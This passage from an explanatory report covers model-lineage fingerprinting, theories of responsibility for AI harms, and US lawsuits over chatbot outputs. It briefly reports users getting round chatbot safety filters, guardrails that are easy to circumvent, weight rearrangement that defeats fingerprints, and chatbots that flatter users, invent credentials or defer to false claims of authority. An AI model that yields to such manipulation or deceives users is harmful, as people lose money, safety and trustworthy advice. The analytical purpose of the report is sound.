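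B may refuse to hand over its weights. An investigator who can only put questions to the assistant can look at its mistakes instead, much as scholars work out which manuscript a scribe copied by finding errors that two manuscripts share. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Put 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the original model, with the options in several different orders.
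2. Choose 40 questions on which it firmly prefers a wrong answer that an unrelated model tends not to give.
3. Put those 40 to the suspect in four orders each, and calculate the share of the 160 replies that repeat the original's mistake.

The choice of questions greatly affects how well agreement between two models' answers shows that one was fine-tuned from the other. On 40 random questions, a fine-tuned version of one Qwen model agreed with its parent 32 times, and an unrelated model agreed with that parent 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10.

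Across 770 pairs of public models, the test identified 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched at most 1% of the unrelated ones. It also worked when the researchers changed the system prompt, gave the model a role to play or added retrieved documents. This matters because B's assistant has a system prompt that an outsider can't remove.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, compare what models are about to say rather than what they get wrong. They give each model 250 unfinished prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and record its 20 likeliest next tokens. For each prompt, the similarity of models a and b is

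|Fₐ ∩ F_b| / |Fₐ ∪ F_b|,

the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either. Averaged over all the prompts, this separates families of models moderately well. A random pair from the same family scores higher than a random pair from different families about 86% of the time.

The method is much worse at finding the exact parent. For five models that DeepSeek had built from other companies' models, the true parent was always among the top two of 33 candidates, but it ranked first only once. More seriously, models trained separately on identical data were more similar on average (0.48) than fine-tuned models were to their actual parents (0.39). Wu and colleagues therefore offer no threshold for declaring that one model derives from another, and recommend the method for narrowing a list of candidates.

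The three methods cope differently with changes to a model:

| Change | modelDNA | Stemma | TokenPrint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Ranked the true parent first in all 13 cases, some of them heavily retrained | Part of the overall 87.8%, with no separate rate | Similarity to the parent ranged from 0.81 after one developer's own post-training to 0.26 after another company's retraining |
| Merging (averaging several models' weights) | Can estimate each parent's share if the true parents are on the list of candidates | Part of the overall 87.8%, with no separate rate | No merged models in the main tests |
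| Deliberate disguise | Rearranging the weights can defeat three of the four signals, and large-scale retraining may defeat them all | Not tested, but an owner could change how the model answers known public questions | Not part of the main tests |

The best-documented merge combined three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA estimated 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29. But if the true parent isn't on the list of candidates, the tool can give a grandparent a large share that doesn't match any proportion used in the merge. It also missed one true descendant whose makers had expanded it from 32 layers to 48. No weight fingerprint can detect distillation, where someone trains a separate model on another model's answers, because none of the weights carry over.

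### Why a false accusation is the worst error

If a test misses a descendant, the investigators are no worse off than before. But a false match can lead them to accuse an innocent company of theft, or to blame a developer for a harmful output from a model it never made.

In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between layer-by-layer measurements of a Huawei model and one from Alibaba. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before they saw the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The group's analysis then disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it. modelDNA therefore prints the range for unrelated pairs beside each score and describes the weights only as "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model.

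A low error rate can still produce many false accusations. Suppose A screens 10,000 models, of which 10 descend from its own. At Stemma's rates, A would correctly flag about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. False matches also accumulate when investigators compare one suspect with many possible parents. If each of 50 unrelated candidates has an independent 1% chance of a false match, the chance that at least one matches is about 40%.

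Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, tackle the second problem by testing all the candidates together. They measure how far each candidate's responses are from the suspect's, then shuffle the distances among the candidates many times to see how close the nearest one would come by luck. If the real nearest candidate is closer than luck would explain, they name it as an ancestor, remove it and repeat the test on the rest. They prove that, with enough prompts,

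P(M* ⊆ M̂) ≥ 1 − α,

where M* is the set of true ancestors, M̂ is the set that the method names and α is an error rate chosen in advance. With α at 5% and two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both 96% of the time and named 2.1 models on average.

Those results are good, but the guarantee limits the wrong error, the chance of missing an ancestor. A method that named every candidate would also satisfy it. The shuffling does protect unrelated models from being named when all the candidates are equally far from the suspect, but in practice some unrelated models are closer than others, perhaps because of shared training data. Qiu and colleagues also prove that their method will very probably name exactly the true ancestors, but only if every ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated model. Similarity scores from Wu and colleagues suggest that this condition can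 fail.

A false claim can also be deliberate. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who wants credit for another company's model and presents a close relative, such as its grandparent, as the parent. A similarity test could easily support that claim, because the two models are related. For suspected theft, the paper describes a cautious procedure. The owner first compares the models' answers without access to the suspect model's weights, then, if the suspicion holds up, seeks those weights through legal channels.

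### Proving who altered the model

Suppose the fingerprints leave no doubt that the assistant descends from A's model. They still don't show that B fine-tuned it. A stranger could have done so and posted the result under a false name, and B could have downloaded it and added only a system prompt. An investigator with both sets of weights can calculate exactly what changed,

Δ = θ(assistant) − θ(original),

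and can rerun C's conversation with and without the change. But Δ is the same whoever ran the training. Even tracing the gullibility to a particular kind of training data wouldn't reveal who chose the data.

Evidence of who shaped a model's behaviour has to come from outside the model, for example from the account that uploaded it, copies of the training data on someone's disks, or a contract. A cryptographic signature on the file shows that the holder of a certain key vouched for the weights and that nobody has changed them since, but the signer may have got them from someone else.

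Identifying who wrote the prompts is a separate task from identifying the model or who fine-tuned it. When Chinese state-sponsored attackers used Claude for espionage, the model was running on Anthropic's own service, so the company knew the model was its own and had to work out who was giving it instructions. Hugging Face started with a record of the intruder's actions and had to identify the model. In the misled customer case, C's account and B's logs could identify C as the person who lied, while the best evidence that B did the fine-tuning might be an invoice for computing time.

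## How should blame be shared among developers, fine-tuners and users?

Suppose the invoice turns up, and everyone agrees that A trained the model, B fine-tuned it and C lied to it. All three could still deny blame for the customer's loss. A didn't write the advice, B never spoke to the customer, and C only typed a few sentences into a product that B had sold as careful.

### Can a harm be nobody's fault?

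Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that learning machines can do things for which nobody is responsible. He thinks we can fairly hold someone responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do about them. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes this control to the operator through the operating manual. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted what the lift would learn, and nobody told it to strand anyone. Matthias calls such cases, in which nobody had enough control to be responsible, the responsibility gap.

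Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and he rejects blaming the designers, the commanding officer or the machine. He argues that the designers and the officer become less responsible for the machine's decisions as it becomes more autonomous, and that it is hard to see how anyone could hold a machine responsible. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for every death.

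Matthias and Sparrow both look for someone who controlled the particular behaviour, and pass too quickly over the earlier decision to use the machine. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* the lift without a proper warning. This is a large concession, because selling a machine whose behaviour you can't predict is itself a choice. Sparrow holds that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But if I lend my car to a drunk friend and he crashes, I am partly to blame even though he made his own decisions on the road.

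A language model also differs from the lift, which changed itself after the sale. B's assistant changed because B trained it.

New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Farrar (2026) points out in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that nobody at City Hall wrote those answers. But the city chose to give legal guidance through a system that could make it up, so somebody there bears some responsibility.

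In Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, a responsibility gap exists when we would normally look for someone to hold responsible, but nobody can fairly be held responsible. It isn't a gap if there is a culprit whom investigators can't identify. Critics whom Löhr cites suspect that many supposed gaps are really accidents, or carelessness by a company that should have tested more. Löhr thinks chatbots create a clearer gap, because a statement or promise commits the speaker to a particular listener. If a chatbot tells you something false, it can't really owe you an apology, and nobody else made the statement. This is less of a problem for C's customer, because C's firm gave her the advice as its own.

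When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to assign any one of them a fair share of the blame. This is known as the problem of many hands. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous AI agents may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". An agent might keep running after its owner has died. Farrar describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers, who consider responsibility diffuse when thousands of developers have copied and modified an open model, unless its creator was malicious or extremely careless.

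Giving people clear roles in advance can prevent some unfair blame. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties, so that an engineer, for example, doesn't have to choose between a deadline and safety. Badly designed roles tend to leave the nearest human with all the blame. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. The paper calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

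Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for what military robots do. This would make that person answerable, but not blameworthy. If I agree to take the blame for your driving, I may owe your victims money, but I haven't driven badly. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts that the responsibility gap matters so much, and argues that artificial agents don't threaten what we ought to care about in holding people responsible.

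### What "responsible" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the word itself. Porter and colleagues distinguish four senses:

- **Causal:** the party was a cause of the outcome.
- **Role:** the party had tasks or duties that came with its position.
- **Legal:** the party is liable to punishment or has to pay compensation.
- **Moral:** the outcome is attributable to the party, or the party is accountable for it.

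For the causal sense, they suggest a test called NESS, under which a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. This helps when B's fine-tuning and C's lies would each have produced the bad advice alone, because both still pass the test. C's lies together with A's original weights were enough to produce the advice, and that combination would not have been enough without the lies. The same goes for B's fine-tuning together with an honest description. (Because the software is partly random, "enough" here has to mean something like "enough to make the advice likely".)

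The test is only whether a party was *a* cause, so A passes it too. Moral responsibility requires more. Porter and colleagues attribute an outcome to a party that was a cause of it, could practically have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. This is less demanding than Watson's attributability, because the act only has to be voluntary and needn't express anyone's values. To be accountable, the party must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. A developer that foresees some misuse of its model and releases it anyway may therefore not be accountable, if it took every precaution anyone could fairly ask for.

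### Grounds for a larger or smaller share

Arguments about how to divide blame usually rest on what a party knew, controlled, gained or could have foreseen, or on whether someone else later freely chose to do harm. These factors give different results for a developer who publishes weights knowing that others can remove the safeguards, a fine-tuner who accidentally causes broad harm, and a user who deceives the system.

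Knowledge counts most clearly against the deceptive user, who knows exactly which statements are false. The developer knows only that somebody will remove the safeguards. Makers of kitchen knives similarly know that somebody will use one to stab someone, and we don't normally blame them. Such knowledge counts for more if the possible harm is very grave, if the release adds a lot to what a wrongdoer could already do, or if the developer ignored an easy precaution. A developer is therefore more to blame if its model helps people make pathogens than if it gives bad financial advice, especially since filtering the pretraining data seems to work for the first problem but not the second.

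If blame required actual knowledge of the harm, the accidental fine-tuner would be blameless, and so would any company that avoided testing its products. A foreseeability standard instead judges them by what a careful party would have expected, which can change quickly. Before 2025, hardly anyone could have expected that training a model on insecure code would make it praise dictators. Now that Betley and colleagues have published this result, a company that fine-tunes models for a living ought to know about it, though a hobbyist might still have an excuse.

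A developer has no control over copies of its weights on other people's machines, so we should look at what it controlled before the release, such as its training data, its tests and its warnings to fine-tuners. If we considered only the moment of harm, the developer would be blameless, and it would have a reason to give up control as early as possible. Similarly, we blame a driver who falls asleep for setting off exhausted, even though he had no control over the car once he was asleep. The fine-tuner usually has more control after the release, because it can retest or withdraw its own product. A user controls little beyond the prompt and what happens to the answer, but this still gives a deceptive user substantial control.

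Benefit is a better reason to make someone pay than to blame them. If C's firm earned a commission without knowing about the lies, it should give the money back, but it did nothing wrong by receiving it. Gain does affect how much risk a party may fairly impose on others. A fine-tuner that skips a week of testing to win a contract has a worse excuse than one that skips it to get a medical tool to a hospital in an emergency. A developer can gain even from giving its weights away, since a popular free model can bring it customers and staff.

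The last ground is the most disputed. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people tend to single out free and deliberate human actions as causes, as Carro and Lagnado (2026) recount in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. A developer could argue on this basis that it isn't responsible for harm done by someone who strips out the safeguards. But one person's free and deliberate act doesn't always clear others of blame. If a decorator leaves a client's front door open while out buying paint and a burglar walks in, the decorator is still to blame, because keeping burglars out was the reason to shut the door.

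A later wrong therefore does less to excuse an earlier party whose job included guarding against it. B sold its assistant to people who earn money by selling funds, so it should have guarded against dishonest advisers. A had less reason to think about dishonest advisers in particular, but plenty of reason to think about people who remove safeguards. The accidental fine-tuner is unlikely to break the chain of causation, because it chose to train the model but didn't choose the harm. A developer that failed to warn the fine-tuner would still be partly to blame.

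The assistant's reply doesn't stop C from being a cause of the customer's loss either. If C had told the same lies to a trainee, who passed on bad advice in good faith, C would be just as much to blame.

### Three versions of the misled customer

The original case didn't specify who knew what. In the first two versions below, C backs up the false description with a forged email from a supervisor. In the third, C is honest.

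| Who knew | What happened | Blame for A | Blame for B | Blame for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only C | A had warned fine-tuners to check for lost caution. B did so, and its assistant resisted every dishonest adviser in the tests. C's forgery was better than any of them. | Little or none | Little | Severe |
| B and C | A gave the same warning. B's tests showed that the assistant believed almost any claim of approval, and B launched it anyway to meet a sales target. | Little or none | Serious | Severe |
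| Only A | A had found that fine-tuning on advisers' records made its model defer to anyone who claimed authority, but left this out of its documentation. B ran the usual tests. C confused two customers with the same name. | Serious | Little, unless the usual tests were plainly inadequate | Some, for carelessness |

In the third version, C is likely to become the crumple zone because C is the only one of the three the customer has met. C made a mistake that advisers make all the time, while A kept quiet about a fault that it knew could turn such mistakes into large losses.

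B's conduct is much worse in the second version, but C does exactly the same thing in both, so there is no reason to blame C less in the second. If the shares of blame had to add up to 100%, B's recklessness would reduce C's share, and a dishonest adviser could reduce their own blame by choosing a careless supplier. For the same reason, a user's malice doesn't automatically reduce a developer's blame.

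Blame depends on how far each party's conduct fell short of what it should have done, so the blame assigned to different parties need not add up to a fixed total. If five people push a car off a cliff together, each is to blame for destroying the whole car. Compensation does have a fixed total, because the customer lost a definite sum and shouldn't recover it three times over. The Shapley shares calculated earlier also had to add up, because they divided a definite rise in the rate of bad advice, so they can't be read as shares of blame. Even without a fixed total, the blame each party can receive is limited by what it did.

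In the first version, C's cunning makes B less to blame than if C had told a crude lie and B's assistant had accepted it. This is because B couldn't reasonably have foreseen or stopped such a good forgery, not because there is a fixed amount of blame and C has taken more of it.

The total blame can also be close to zero. Suppose A and B behave as they do in the first version, and C makes an understandable mistake that the assistant has no way to catch. The customer still loses her savings. This is about as close as the example gets to a real responsibility gap, but such gaps aren't unique to AI. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, partly because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Taxes and insurance exist partly for such cases, and A, B and C's firm could agree beforehand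 on who would compensate a customer if nobody was at fault.

### How people actually assign blame

Carro and Lagnado asked people in Britain and the United States about a user, Henry Brown, whose AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. When Brown had only asked the system to "generate money quickly", the system's blame averaged 73.7 and Brown's 49.7. When he had told it to break into the accounts, the system's blame averaged 47.4 and Brown's 86.7.

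Another experiment added a developer to the story. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had discovered the danger in testing and released the system anyway. In the version where Brown only asked for money, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally in the two versions, although on most views ignoring a known danger is worse than failing to look for one. Adding the developer lowered Brown's ratings, especially when he had only asked for money, but hardly changed the AI system's. So participants did partly divide blame, at least among the humans, although the separate scales didn't require them to.

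Other experiments found no such trade-off between humans and machines. In *Hazardous machinery*, people blamed a robot more for an accident if the story called it autonomous, but they blamed the humans in charge of its safe operation about as much either way.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people examples of manipulative chatbot behaviour and asked who was responsible. When a chatbot invented a professional licence number, 22 named the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it produced a list of references that looked fabricated, 13 named the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. Six people blamed the user for a case of excessive flattery, and one participant said that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot. The sample was small and skewed young, so the exact counts matter less than how much they varied between examples.

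Whether people think an artificial creature belongs to its maker can also depend on what it does. *The Moral Standing of Created Agents* (2026) reports seven experiments with 2,499 participants. In several of them, an inventor called Eliza makes a living creature from human body parts, and it leaves her lab and either drowns a dog or saves one. People were more inclined to say that the creature belonged to Eliza if it had drowned the dog. But when a circus put the creature on show, they were less inclined to say that she deserved a share of the profits if it had done harm. People may have called the creature hers partly to hold her responsible. The effect on ownership disappeared when Eliza had intended the creature to be peaceful. It also didn't appear for robots in a supplementary experiment, so it may not extend to chatbots.

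These results describe how people assign blame but don't show that they assign it correctly. In one of the experiments, some participants read only that Eliza had used body parts from a morgue, and whether the dog lived or died still affected their answers, even though she had done the same thing either way. People may be right that outcomes matter, but that needs an argument beyond the fact that many people think so. Ordinary judgments can also conflict with principles that most philosophers accept, such as that praise requires intent. *Moral Bookkeeping* (2023) cites evidence that people give substantial praise to someone who brings about a good outcome by accident.

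Carro and Lagnado call their approach descriptive. Shi and colleagues argue that human organisations should be accountable for manipulative chatbots, even though some of their participants blamed the model or the user. Such studies are still useful to a company that wants to know whom its customers will blame.

Wording alone can also affect how much blame people assign. Carro and Lagnado told one group that Brown's AI system consisted of a language model, which planned the hack, and a separate tool, which carried it out. When Brown had only asked for money, this group gave him an average blame rating of 28.2, compared with 49.7 from those told it was a single system, even though he had typed the same request in both versions.

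## Can a developer escape liability by showing that a user manipulated the system?

Companies sued over a chatbot's output often blame the user. US courts have no special rule for manipulated AI systems, so a company has to rely on older doctrines about product misuse and wrongdoing by third parties. Most of these doctrines depend on whether the company should have foreseen the manipulation. This makes the defence harder for developers, because they know by now that users try to jailbreak chatbots.

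### Misuse, superseding cause and comparative fault

Someone harmed by a chatbot would usually sue in tort, the part of the law that covers wrongs other than broken contracts. She can claim that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, or that it sold a defective product, in which case it may be liable even if it was careful. The company can then point to someone else's conduct in several ways. The details vary between states, and the table roughly follows California law because many of the suits against OpenAI are there.

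| Doctrine | What the company has to show | Result if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Product misuse | Someone used the product in a way so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and this was the real cause of the harm | The company owes nothing |
| Superseding cause | A later act brought about the harm, and it wasn't among the dangers the company should have guarded against | The company owes nothing |
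| Comparative fault | Someone else, perhaps the victim, was also at fault | The company bears only part of the cost |

A developer can lose even if nobody had seen a particular jailbreak before, as long as it should have expected users to get past the safeguard somehow. A manufacturer has to foresee the general kind of accident, not the exact one. For example, if a dining chair collapses under a standing adult, its maker can't defend it by saying that chairs are for sitting on, because people have always stood on chairs to change light bulbs. The maker would have a better defence if the owner had propped up his car with the chair and crawled underneath.

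The rule on superseding cause is much like the one in the earlier case of the decorator who left a client's door open. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, a later act, even a crime, doesn't excuse an earlier party whose conduct was careless because of the risk of that act. The main complaint against company B is that it sold an assistant that was easy to deceive to people with a motive to lie, so C's lie can hardly break the chain of causation.

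Comparative fault would help B more. A jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the percentages must add up to 100, although moral blame has no fixed total. Suppose the customer lost $400,000 and the jury puts 60% of the fault on C and 40% on B. B's share is $160,000. But California law generally makes each wrongdoer liable for all of a victim's financial losses, so the customer could collect the full $400,000 from B. B would then have to recover $240,000 from C, who may not have it.

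She would have trouble suing over a defective product, because product liability mostly covers injuries and damaged property rather than lost savings. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that a federal court in New York dismissed claims about an addictive online platform because state law required a physical injury. It is also unclear whether a chatbot is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, and expects negligence claims to depend on causation and the facts of each case.

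A developer may not need the misuse defence if it can win on broader grounds. These include the First Amendment's protection of speech and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for content someone else provided. Mondaq describes a two-phase defence in which the developer argues immunity first and turns to ordinary product liability only if the claims survive.

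### Did the New York Times hack ChatGPT?

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, citing near-verbatim copies of its articles that ChatGPT had produced. OpenAI told the court in February 2024 that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use", according to Reuters' *OpenAI says New York Times 'hacked' ChatGPT to build copyright lawsuit*.

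The Times replied that it could get the stories by typing in the first few words or sentences of its own articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). The newspaper said OpenAI was accusing it of wrongdoing for detecting a theft.

"Hacked" is a strange word for this, since the Times didn't break into anything. More importantly, if a model is given only the opening of an article and completes it nearly word for word without looking it up online, the rest of the text must have come from its weights. The completion is therefore good evidence that the model had memorised the article, however much effort the prompting took.

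OpenAI has a better point about how often this happens. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI still maintains that the Times went to elaborate lengths to manipulate its prompts, and that people don't use ChatGPT this way. A successful prompt shows that ChatGPT can reproduce the text, but ordinary users may hardly ever trigger this. Both points matter in a copyright case, because memorised text is evidence of what OpenAI copied during training, and how often users get that text affects whether ChatGPT takes readers away from the Times. The effect on the market is one factor courts weigh when deciding whether copying was "fair use" and so lawful.

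Records of real conversations would show this better than prompts chosen by either side. The Times demanded 20 million of them. According to OpenAI, this was partly to look for people using ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall. OpenAI objected that the demand invaded its users' privacy, but the court ordered it to comply, and it gave the Times access to a version with identifying details removed.

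The judge dismissed some of the Times's claims in April 2025 and more in August 2026, which left fair use as the main issue. OpenAI lists both orders among its successes but mentions no ruling that accepted the hacking argument. In October 2026, news organisations asked the judge not to rule that training on their articles is fair use (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). In early November, publishers claiming 10.8 million works were still waiting for a decision (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). That decision may not settle the hacking argument, because the judge could rule on the training without deciding whether the Times's prompts were a fair test.

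### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged and helped him.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. According to a report in Carrier Management, a trade journal, the company said that Raine had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also accused Raine of breaking the terms of use and deliberately getting around the safety filters by disguising his intentions.

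Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes OpenAI's list of possible causes: "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". OpenAI's lawyers seem to have included every version of the defence they could think of. A defendant that leaves a defence out of its answer may lose the right to raise it later, so the list is weak evidence of what OpenAI would argue at trial.

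The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management reports. The family also accuses the company of releasing the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted only selected parts of the chats, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

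"Unforeseeable" looks like the weakest item on OpenAI's list. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company relied on its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. But a company has no reason to prohibit a use it can't foresee. The rule may still help OpenAI as a warning or as evidence that it took some care.

Such terms also may not bind a user. Eric Goldman, a scholar of internet law, told the broadcaster KQED that courts are inconsistent about whether users have to follow updated terms of service, and that a lot depends on how the website presents them. Raine's age makes the defence harder still, because California lets minors cancel most contracts and its courts judge a child's carelessness by what could be expected of a child that age.

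The 100 referrals could help either side. A jury might conclude from them that OpenAI did enough. But they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger, which would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, but there are exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a defendant can be liable if its wrongful conduct caused a mental state in which the person couldn't control the suicidal impulse. So the case may depend more on what the jury concludes about Raine's state of mind and ChatGPT's effect on it than on how he got past the filters.

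No ruling on the misuse defence had been reported by the start of December 2026. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated the case with others against OpenAI and paused them, over the Raines' opposition. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a joint team of lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The coordinated cases had grown from 12 to 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still litigating them that day.

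Other plaintiffs are challenging the safeguards themselves. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the complaints describe some of its guardrails as easy to circumvent. If that is true, it weakens the misuse defence, which works best when a company's safeguards fell only to an ingenious attack. It is much harder for a developer to blame a user for getting past safeguards that almost anyone could bypass.

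### What could the company have known?

Raine used ChatGPT himself, so OpenAI can point to his own choices and the terms he accepted. It can't make either argument against a stranger whom a user attacks. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

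OpenAI can raise this defence without showing that the shooter tricked ChatGPT, though a user who hides his purpose does leave less for anyone to notice. The strength of the defence depends on how one describes what the company should have foreseen. OpenAI may well have had no idea what this man was planning, but it could certainly have foreseen that *some* user would plan violence. A claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly requires only that general expectation, so the defence is weaker against it than against a claim that OpenAI should have warned someone, which requires knowledge about the particular man.

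US law doesn't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. A chatbot's developer isn't a therapist, although users often confide in chatbots.

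Extending such a duty to chatbots would put harmless people at risk of being reported to the police. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week. If a filter wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of them as dangerous, OpenAI would report about 10,000 harmless people every week.

The result can depend on what the company knew. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that a federal judge in another suit against OpenAI treated failure to warn as depending on which risks the defendant knew about. Knowledge is also central to the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that families accuse the company of failing to notify law enforcement about the alleged shooter. If they can prove that OpenAI had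 noticed warning signs in the alleged shooter's conversations, the company can't use the answer it gave in Florida.

### When the manipulation comes from inside

When Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in May 2025, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, which it said had violated its policies and bypassed its usual review. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review.

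xAI offered this as a public explanation, not as a defence to a lawsuit, and it would make a poor defence. A jailbreaking user can reach only the user's side of the conversation. Whoever changed Grok's prompt had access to something that xAI alone was supposed to control. An employer is usually liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if they were disobeying instructions. If the change was too far outside anyone's job for that rule to apply, an injured person could still argue that xAI had been careless about who could alter the prompt.

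The promised checks would not prove that carelessness, because US courts generally don't accept later repairs as evidence of earlier negligence. If they did, companies would have a reason to leave dangerous things unrepaired. The fact that the change was "unauthorized" mainly matters between xAI and the person who made it. Readers who saw the claims had no way to know which of Grok's instructions xAI had approved.

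### What California's AB 316 rules out

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the AI itself by arguing that it autonomously caused the harm a plaintiff alleges. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*).

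The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reported that no defendant was known to have won with this argument, but Air Canada had tried a similar one. In 2022 its chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because he should have applied before flying. It described the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

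The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, an industry group, opposed the bill because they feared that judges would use it to exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other parties. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the bill only stops defendants from claiming that the AI caused the harm on its own. Plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case, and defendants can still present evidence against it.

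AB 316 therefore barely affects the manipulation defence. It bars defendants from arguing that the AI did it by itself, which is nearly the opposite of arguing that a user made it do it. In a Californian court, B couldn't argue that its assistant had recommended the risky fund autonomously, but it could still argue that C had lied to the assistant. C's firm used the assistant, so it couldn't blame the assistant's autonomy either, but it could blame B for building an assistant that was easy to deceive.

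The two defences are harder to separate when a user's request was vague. Henry Brown, the fictional user mentioned earlier, told an AI system to make money quickly and found that it had hacked bank accounts. AB 316 would prevent his lawyer from arguing that the system chose to hack of its own accord, but it allows arguments about foreseeability, so the lawyer could argue that Brown had no reason to expect hacking. A jury might not see much difference. A developer could similarly argue that nobody could have predicted what its training would produce. Judges will have to decide when evidence that a system was unpredictable amounts to the forbidden defence.

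### Google's own words

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear with its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the arguments that users can check the summaries themselves and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

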